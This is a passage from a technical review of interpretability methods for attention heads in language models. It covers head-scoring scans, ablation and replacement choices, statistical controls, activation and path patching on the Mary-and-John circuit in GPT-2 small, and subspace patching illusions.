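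The paper also compares the method with a score based on plain attention. The overlap between the top 20 heads for text and the top 20 for pictures was 0.38 with the new score and 0.21 with plain attention, and the paper attributes this difference to the causal nature of the new score. But among the top four heads, the overlap was 0.14 with the new score and 0.33 with plain attention. A larger overlap between text heads and picture heads is not evidence that the model's answer depends on those heads.

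### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over attention weights mentioned earlier dates from 2019, before anyone scored heads for retrieval. Most of the models at issue were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one layer of attention that weighted the words before the final decision. People often presented these weights as the reason for the decision. If a classifier judged a film review negative and gave "awful" a large weight, that word was taken to be the reason for the judgment.

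In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this use of attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. The original weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction.

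Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that someone substitutes afterwards for a single text are not weights the model would have produced. They also argued that the model may have used its original weights even if a second set gives the same prediction. One of the tests they proposed compares the model with one whose attention weights are all equal. On some datasets the equal-weight model did about as well, so attention had little to explain there.

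Jain and Wallace's doubts still apply directly to the induction score and the retrieval score, which consist entirely of attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies to interventions, which also put a model into states it might never reach by itself. Gema and colleagues mention Bastings and Filippova, who argued in 2020 that gradient-based scores, which estimate how much the output would change with a small change in each input word, are more reliable than attention. Logit-Contribution Scoring addresses the same problem by measuring how much a head's output contributes to the answer.

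### What a scan is good for

The clearest advantage of a scan is that it takes little compute. Logit-Contribution Scoring scores all heads at once with one run of the model per trial, whereas activation patching needs an additional run for every head. Gema and colleagues put the difference at roughly a factor of 100 for their six models, so they patched only two of them. With Wu and colleagues' threshold, a scan reduces the 1,024 heads of a model like Llama-2-7B to between 30 and 60, few enough to test one by one. Removing these heads usually damages retrieval far more than removing random ones.

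A shortlist can also carry over to related models. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and those of versions trained further from it. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is not very informative, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and head 5 in one model does not correspond to head 5 in another.

The scan alone is enough for some purposes, such as finding the passage that supports an answer. The heads that *MULTATTNATTRIB* selects point to the right passage more accurately than the same model does when prompted for the source. On questions about text, the method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for prompting, and took about 2 seconds instead of 16. Users can check its accuracy against labelled examples without establishing what caused the answer.

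A causal claim still requires testing the heads on separate prompts, for which Gema and colleagues used 800 trials. Because the detectors agree so little, it also makes sense to combine the shortlists from two of them. Even then, a low score is a poor reason to rule out a head. For example, the earlier head that an induction head depends on scores near zero for induction because it attends one position back.

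## Removing a head and measuring the loss

In an ablation, a researcher removes a head's output, or part of what the head does, and records how much worse the model performs. How the ablation is done matters a great deal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, not counting the outcome measure, and shows that seven earlier studies each made a different set of choices.

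Huang's experiments are a good worked example because they include an early mistake and a result that weakened when repeated. The paper is a single-author preprint on two small models, GPT-2 small and its smaller relative DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, so its numbers are weak evidence about current models. The 200 prompts were word lists of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", which the model should continue with w4.

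### What to remove

Most researchers remove the head's whole output. Every later layer then receives a changed residual stream, so later heads may attend to different positions and pass on different content. The measured loss includes both effects.

Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head without changing the attention patterns of later heads. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two runs on the same input. The first records every attention weight, and the second removes the head but reuses the recorded weights, so only the content those heads move can change. The paper got similar results with and without fixing the weights. Olsson and colleagues point out that fixing them is useful in models without MLP layers, because removing a head is then the same as subtracting from the logits every term that contains it.

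Removing a head while keeping the other heads' recorded attention weights can hide the removed head's importance. In the induction mechanism, an earlier head supplies information that determines where the induction head attends. If the induction head keeps its recorded attention weights, it still attends to the right position after the earlier head is removed, so the earlier head looks unimportant.

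An experiment can also remove only a head's attention pattern and keep its values. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced a head's pattern with its average over a dataset, or with equal attention to all permitted positions. Setting the query q to zero in the formula given earlier also produces equal attention, because every product q · k_j is then zero and the softmax gives all positions the same weight. The paper applied both replacements to heads that detect a sentence's main auxiliary verb, in 59 models. Accuracy on familiar data stayed perfect in all of them, and the average change on unfamiliar data was close to zero. The models therefore did not depend on these heads' attention patterns, even though the patterns were recognisable.

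A narrower removal blocks only one of a head's sources of information. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They subtracted 10,000 from a head's attention scores for the image before the softmax, which makes those weights zero, but the head can still attend to the text. The loss then reflects only what the head gets from the image.

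A method's name does not always describe what it removes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls its procedure "value-stream zeroing", but the procedure removes the head's whole output, because it sets the head's vector to zero after attention and before the output projection. It leaves queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.

### Where the hook goes

A hook is code that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the numbers passing through. To remove a single head, the hook has to act before the output projection mixes the heads' results. In GPT-2 small, the vector z that enters the projection has 768 numbers, 64 from each of a layer's 12 heads. Zeroing the first 64 removes the first head, whereas doing the same after the projection removes part of every head's contribution.

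Huang measured how much this mistake mattered in the existing code. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook were almost uncorrelated with those measured with the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the two lists again had no head in common.

The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty version also changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's code therefore runs tests before the experiment to check that the hook zeroes only the requested head's slice of z, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

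### What to put in its place

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, which Huang used. However, the head almost certainly never output exactly zero in training. Its attention weights sum to one, so it always writes a weighted average of its values, and later layers have adapted to receiving one. Some heads come close to zero by attending to the first token, but for most heads a zero output is new to the later layers. Huang acknowledges that part of the loss may come from this unfamiliar input.

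*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input is. Later layers can rely on this constant, so zeroing the head may badly damage the model even though the head carries no information about the prompt.

Mean ablation avoids this by inserting the head's average output. One can write the output on prompt x as

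h(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average and δ(x) is what varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zero ablation on this ground, for a study that asked how far benchmark scores fall without a head's contribution. The paper interprets a large loss only as evidence that the head is necessary "under complete removal".

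The average depends on the prompts that go into it. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed the same. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, one name occurs twice, so an average over those would still signal a repeated name, which is part of what the model needs. For the head H from the earlier example, an average over other questions about where someone moved might still indicate to later layers that the answer is a city.

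Zero and mean ablation can give different answers without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the model, but replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the mechanism depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

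A third method, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. The model does produce such vectors, but they may carry wrong information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two sources of loss that apply to all these methods. The loss from deleting information about the prompt measures what the head contributed, but the replacement can add loss of its own by "spoofing" later layers, either making the prompt look like a different one or contradicting other components' outputs.

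To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces h(x)

No other replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average than a*. Since a* also contains no information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from other replacements to spoofing. They tested this on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task. For the median component, the loss with a* was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. On this account, spoofing causes about nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation for a typical component.

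The median component matters little to the task, and researchers report the heads that matter most, so we cannot assume that nine tenths of every published effect is an artefact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. When an effect is this large, the choice between zero and the mean makes little difference. It may decide the result for smaller effects, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with another replacement.

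### What to measure

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's word lists correctly, but got none of the comparison task right, which was adding two numbers up to 20. Accuracy on the additions was already 0.0%, so removing a head could not lower it. Accuracy on the word lists could fall, but only if removing a head made the model rank another word above the right one.

The log-probability of the right answer has neither problem. It averaged −0.83 nats (units of natural logarithm) on the lists and −7.44 on the additions, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

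Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a more general reason to avoid accuracy when looking for important components. Several heads usually contribute to an answer, and no single head determines it. Accuracy can miss a large contribution that doesn't push the answer over the threshold, and can make a small one that does look like the sole cause. Plain probabilities are continuous, but they also distort the size of contributions, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

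Heimersheim and Nanda consider log-probability a good measure with two weaknesses. It hardly rises once the model is confident, and it isn't specific. In Huang's task, a head that makes all four list words more likely raises the log-probability of w4, just as a head that singles out w4 does. The difference between the logit of w4 and those of the other three words would separate the two cases, and they trust logit differences most. But a logit difference can also mislead, since it also grows when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely. They recommend calculating several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

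One reason to use accuracy to confirm a finding is that users usually care whether the answer is right. This requires a task on which the model scores well away from both 0% and 100%.

### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

Measuring 144 heads and reporting only the five largest effects overstates those effects on average, because some heads rank in the top five partly by chance. To avoid this, Huang split the 200 lists in half before measuring anything, chose the five heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so chance had little effect on the selection.

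On the second half, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. Resampling the lists gave a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. A loss of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

Both halves of the prompt set came from the same generator and the same pool of common English words. The split therefore guards against selecting heads because of chance results on particular prompts, but it doesn't show that the heads matter for copying in ordinary text. Huang also used only one split and did not check whether another would have selected the same five heads.

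### Matched controls

Interpreting a loss of 0.412 requires knowing what removing other heads does. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but none of the selected heads. The second group controls for layer, because early heads feed every later layer and removing one may do more damage whatever its function. Huang had already measured the effect of removing each head separately and averaged those results for each set, so the controls needed no further runs of the model, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed at once.

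| Huang's results | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on word lists | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on additions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss on lists, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Loss on lists, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Loss on lists, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Loss on lists minus loss on additions, selected heads | 0.139 (p = 0.078) | 0.492 (p = 0.001) |
| Loss on lists minus loss on additions, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

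None of the 1,000 random sets, and none of the 1,000 layer-matched sets, reached the loss of the selected heads in either model. The formula for the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k the number that did at least as well as the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000 this gives 0.001, the lowest value the test can produce.

Many studies use weaker controls. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) drew its random heads from any layer except the last, so its comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heads' function from that of their position in the model. Using only one random set is also inadequate, even if the set is well matched. Kadir and Sonntag forced the attention of sets of 100 heads onto one part of a picture and scored how far the answer followed. Layer-matched random sets scored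 from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier papers had each compared their heads with one random set, and with a spread this wide, that set could have made their heads look excellent or useless.

Comparing the selected heads with random ones doesn't rule out that the selected heads are more important to everything the model does. Kadir and Sonntag tested this by trying to cause as much general damage as possible, blocking the image from whole layers and from random sets of up to 400 heads. These sets scored at most 0.025 on their measure of how much the model depends on the heads, compared with about 0.125 for their best sets of 100 heads. Huang tested for general damage with the addition task.

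### What Huang's numbers support

The five heads in GPT-2 small affect copying far more than other heads do, including heads from the same layers, and the effect also appears on new lists. It is much less clear whether the effect is specific to copying. The loss was 0.139 nats larger on the lists than on the additions, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). In the larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

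If the loss from removing the heads is 0.412 on the lists, and the difference between the two tasks is 0.139, then the loss on the additions is 0.273, compared with about 0.018 for random heads. Two thirds of the effect therefore appears on a task that doesn't involve copying a word list, which looks like general disruption.

The additions, however, are a poor comparison. The model can't add, so an ablation has no working computation to break. The loss of 0.273 may only mean that the model became less sure that a number comes next. A task the model can do without copying would be a better test, but Huang used only additions for comparison. The same reservation applies to DistilGPT2, where the difference was large and clearly exceeded that for random heads. That result supports specificity in DistilGPT2, but the five heads there are different ones, so it can't establish whether the same holds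 for GPT-2 small.

The results also don't show a mechanism. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where no earlier head can have written the information that an induction head uses. The residual stream at each position there contains only the token and its place in the text. The other two heads are in the second layer and the last.

A first-layer head can still be important to copying in other ways. It could leave the mark. It could detect that a word has occurred before, which only requires comparing tokens with each other; Wang and colleagues found heads that do this in GPT-2 small. It could also raise the logits of all the words in the text, including w4. Olsson and colleagues note that basic copying heads of this kind exist even in single-layer models, which cannot contain induction heads. Finally, early components may be necessary for nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues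 removed the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, only removing the first stopped the model from doing well on the Mary and John task.

This argument doesn't rule out the two heads in the second and last layers, because they have earlier heads to rely on. Testing them would require checking whether they attend to w4 from the second w3 and raise w4's logit. An ablation score can't show this because it only measures how much worse the answer gets when a head is removed.

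### Stopping early and testing many heads

Huang avoided a common mistake by committing to a single rerun. Suppose a researcher measures a head's effect on 100 prompts, finds that the 95% interval just includes zero, and keeps adding 100 more prompts and rechecking until the interval excludes zero. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall error rate rises above 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often one looks. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard interval after n runs of the model is the average plus or minus

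√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted error rate, for instance 0.05. This is valid if the researcher fixes n in advance. To allow a look after every run, one replaces δ with a smaller allowance for each n:

δ_n = 6δ / (π² n²)

These allowances add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. The resulting interval is wider, at ±0.26 instead of ±0.14 after 100 runs.

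A betting method recovers much of this precision. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average is not m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore discards every m against which the gambler has reached 20 units. The gambler's money grows quickly against wrong values when the scores vary little. On the Mary and John task, Asiaee restored 13 heads of GPT-2 small in disrupted runs and measured what share of the normal logit difference returned. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average share was at least 0.90, and the simpler method needed 1,875.

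A researcher can set a threshold beforehand and stop once the lower end of the interval exceeds it. Losses in nats have no upper limit, so they need an agreed cap first. Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on the interventions most likely to fail, provided they weight the results so that the average still describes the original mix of interventions.

Testing many heads requires a separate correction. The simplest divides δ by the number of heads, which for GPT-2 small gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Huang didn't need this because he tested one set chosen on other data. Anyone testing the heads one by one would need at least 2,879 control draws, since with 1,000 the p-value can't fall below 0.001. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and report that two remained significant after correction. Those two had 250 random controls each, but the other ten had only 20. None of the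 ten could have passed, because the lowest possible p-value with 20 controls is 0.048.

More prompts would not have made Huang's specificity result significant either. The p-value of 0.274 compares the selected heads with other heads, and heads would still vary however precisely each one was measured. A confidence sequence accounts for the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts but, as Asiaee says, doesn't establish that the measure captures the mechanism of interest. If the hook were in the wrong place, the interval would still be valid, but for the effect of an intervention that doesn't remove any particular head.

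## Exchanging activations between matched prompts

An ablation removes everything a head contributed, so the loss doesn't show which part mattered. Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, and the researcher chooses how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from an Italian version locates components that register the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Neither swap finds components that behave the same way on both prompts.

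### One swap, step by step

The method needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which changes one relevant fact. For the Mary and John task they could be:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

The prompts normally need the same number of tokens, because the software takes an activation from one position and inserts it at the same position in the other run. "Mary" and "John" are one token each, so this pair lines up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

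1. Run the clean prompt and cache (save) the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the cached one and let the later layers compute as usual.

The outcome is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A common way to make results comparable is to normalise it:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

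A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.55 on clean sentences. The corrupted sentences swap the roles of the two names, so their logit difference should be about −3.55. Suppose, as an invented example, that restoring one head raises the difference from −3.55 to −1.42. The score is then 2.13/7.10, or 0.30. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small gives a score for every head.

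### Restoring a signal and corrupting one

The three runs above restore a clean signal in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. If the right answer returns, that signal was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead inserts a corrupted signal into a clean run. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the clean signal was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

These tests can give opposite results for the same head. For example, two heads, A and B, might each have a signal that is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. In an AND arrangement, the model answers correctly only if both signals are 1, and in an OR arrangement one is enough.

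| Arrangement | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A = 1, B = 0: answer still wrong | A = 0, B = 1: answer fails |
| OR | A = 1, B = 0: answer returns | A = 0, B = 1: answer survives |

An experimenter who only restores signals would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant in the AND arrangement, and one who only corrupts them would wrongly conclude that both A and B are irrelevant in the OR arrangement.

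*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this more generally for circuits built from AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising can't recover complete OR gates, denoising can't recover complete AND gates, and both recover ADDER gates in full. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant components. A search that corrupts components one after another and leaves them corrupted would discard A, find that B now matters, and report only B.

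A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an answer without doing all the computation that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer because that output already includes the result of the head's copying, but restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still corrupted. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always restores the answer, but doesn't show how the model found it.

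As a group, the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are close to both necessary and sufficient for choosing between the names in sentence pairs that exchange the names' roles. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for the subject, "John"). When Wang and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from sentences with the roles exchanged into clean runs, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, about 95% of the way to the corrupted value. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads in corrupted runs and got a score of 1.04.

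### The corruption determines which heads appear

Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small on 500 of these sentences and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They varied which names they replaced and how they measured the effect.

| Names replaced | Measure | Name movers found (of 3) | Negative name movers found (of 2) | S-inhibition heads found (of 4) |
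|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John", by "Mary" | Logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second "John", by "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "Mary" and first "John", by random names | Logit difference | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "Mary" and first "John", by random names | Probability of "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the metric is the logit difference, changing the corruption removes all the S-inhibition heads from the list and adds the two missing name movers. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to different corruptions tracing different information, which makes sense for these heads. If both names are still in the corrupted text, heads that affect which name is copied can restore "Mary". If "Mary" is no longer in the text, only a head whose saved output contains the name can restore it, because redirecting attention within the text won't find it.

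Probability can miss harmful heads because it is already close to zero in the corrupted run. With the second "John" replaced, the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 cutoff. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected both negative heads with the logit difference but neither with probability.

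Another common corruption adds random noise to the vectors of the important tokens instead of replacing the tokens. This avoids writing a matched prompt, but it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In clean runs, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John", and restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the score only to 0.49. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful by two of the three measures, although Wang and colleagues found that the head helps. Compared with token replacement, noise gave a sharper peak for MLP layers that recall facts but a weaker one for addition and subtraction in another model, so it doesn't always exaggerate effects.

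Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens where possible, and trying several replacements. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring, to narrow down what each component responds to, and varying everything relevant in the prompt when confirming a finished hypothesis. For the head H from the earlier example, exchanging the city in the document would test whether H carries the city, and exchanging the baker's name in the question would test whether H responds to what the question asks. A null result in one test would be only weak evidence about the other.

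### Path patching in the Mary and John circuit

Changing a head's output affects every later layer, so ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that influences other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these cases. It changes what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the input from which a later head forms its query.

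1. Run the original sentence and an altered one with three unrelated names, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the original again with the sender set to its output from the altered sentence and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Recompute the MLP layers.
3. Save what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the original once more with only the receiver set to that saved value, and let everything after it compute normally.

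Freezing the other heads blocks every path from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Altering the direct path to the logits from the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference. Altering the direct path from the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

A direct effect on the logits doesn't prove that a head copies, so Wang and colleagues also ran the copying test described earlier. That test shows only what a name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. In actual sentences, the more these heads attended to a name, the further their output pointed towards that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

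Next, they looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Altering this influence moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that are active at the second "John". Two of those attend to the first "John", and two are induction heads that attend to the word after it. The circuit therefore detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the remaining name.

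Patching also helped to establish what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed the position of the repeated name, changed or reversed its identity, or did both, and inserted the heads' outputs from those sentences into clean runs. A simple formula approximates the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the information about the name's identity is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. For reversed position and correct identity, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The name movers therefore rely mainly on information about where the repeated name is, and less on which name it is. The top rung of the ladder of claims requires this kind of evidence because it shows what a signal contains and how a later head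 uses it.

### Three tests of a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues' final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. They judged it by three criteria. In their notation, F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit. They ran the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). The circuit scored 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56. Circuit faithfulness concerns how well the chosen heads reproduce the model's behaviour, not whether an answer is based on a document.

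*Completeness* requires the two to stay close when the same heads are missing from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms in an OR arrangement and a researcher finds one of them. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but after removal of that mechanism the circuit fails and the model doesn't. The Mary and John circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole group of heads. A search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

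*Minimality* requires each head to matter when some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met this requirement, though some accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness score alone would have favoured a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out, among others, the negative name movers and all the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit, but its incompleteness was easier to demonstrate. Part of the problem, which Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved, is that leaving out heads that lower the score can offset leaving out heads that raise it. One suggested remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution instead of two logits, but that also picks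 up differences unrelated to the task.

The circuit did support a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it less accurate. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small assign a higher probability to the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

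Miller and colleagues question what a figure such as 87% measures. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, so each head in the circuit kept all its connections, including those not in the circuit. Ablating individual connections is a stricter test, because information can then flow only along the connections in the circuit.

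One can test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run or by restoring it in a corrupted run. If the circuit is right, both tests should produce the clean run's answer. A good score on the second test is weaker evidence that the circuit works alone, because the restored heads can also send clean information through parts of the model outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits and found that their scores changed considerably with choices like these. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. In the Mary and John experiments, the averages still contain the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it. The finding that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 move names is better supported, because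 it also rests on their attention and on the copying test.

### Patching one direction instead of a whole head

A head's output is a vector that can carry several kinds of information at once. Researchers who want to isolate one of them often patch a single direction in that vector, or in the activity of an MLP layer, and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1 and p_A and p_B are how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives

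patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can succeed even though the model doesn't use v. For example, a component's activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Exchanging the two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), therefore has no effect on the output.

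If we now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference p_A − p_B is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch has used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the answer, to switch on the second, which was dormant. The result misleadingly suggests that v carries the information. Lin and Liu's list of assumptions for patching has to exclude this kind of dormant path.

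Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They searched for the direction with the largest effect on the answer and found one in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the Mary and John circuit. MLP layers are especially prone to this because their internal activations have more dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions in them have no effect on later layers.

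Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the layer really does represent the information twice, in two directions whose effects cancel, because the same would have to hold for nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the observed cases came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

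The dispute is mainly about what to call such a direction, and under either name it helps to compare patching the direction with patching the whole component. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has almost none, the effect needs more support before it can be treated as the model's normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, and they found a direction for the same position information that held up in further experiments. They argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the problem. The whole-head swaps behind the name-mover result don't have this particular flaw, because they insert an output that the head actually produced.

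### Why a head attended where it did

Patching tests one hypothesis at a time. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are instead meant to map all the important steps behind one answer. The method replaces the MLP layers with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. It holds every attention pattern fixed at its value in the original run to keep these contributions additive.

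Fixing the patterns leaves out the QK half of attention. In the Mary and John sentence, such a graph could show information passing from "Mary" through a name mover to the output, but not that the S-inhibition heads made the name mover attend to "Mary". Those heads act through the name mover's query, and the graph treats the resulting attention weights as given. Similarly, for a question about a document, the graph could trace an answer to a sentence without explaining why the model picked that sentence.

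Later work at Anthropic addressed this by breaking down the attention scores themselves. The query and the key are each roughly a sum of contributions from features, so multiplying out their dot product gives one term for each pair of features:

q · k ≈ sum over i and j of (W_Q f_i) · (W_K g_j)

Here f_i is the vector of a feature at the position that attends, and g_j is the vector of a feature at the position it attends to. A large term might pair "asked for a name" with "is a name". The terms show which features account for a high score before the softmax. They are calculated from a single run, so finding out whether the model would have attended elsewhere without a feature requires intervening on that feature.

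### Combining necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026), Kadir, Hossain and colleagues used patching in both directions to choose heads. They gave five Qwen and Gemma models a short record with a website and its IP address and asked for one of the two. A control prompt contained the same record but asked for the site's category. They patched only the last position, so the two questions could differ in length.

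They removed each head in turn, kept the 50 with the largest losses and calculated for each, with y as the first token of the right answer:

necessity = log p(y) in the retrieval run − log p(y) in the same run with the head's output from the control run

sufficiency = log p(y) in the control run with the head's output from the retrieval run − log p(y) in the control run

selectivity = loss from removing the head on retrieval − average loss on three other tasks

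The other tasks were the category question, a question about what "IP" stands for, and simple arithmetic without a record. Among heads with positive selectivity, Kadir and colleagues took the 20 with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency. They then dropped heads whose activity also flagged prompts that merely mentioned network vocabulary, which left between one and nine per model. Patching the remaining heads together gave these results, in nats:

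| Model | Heads | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sufficiency, random heads |
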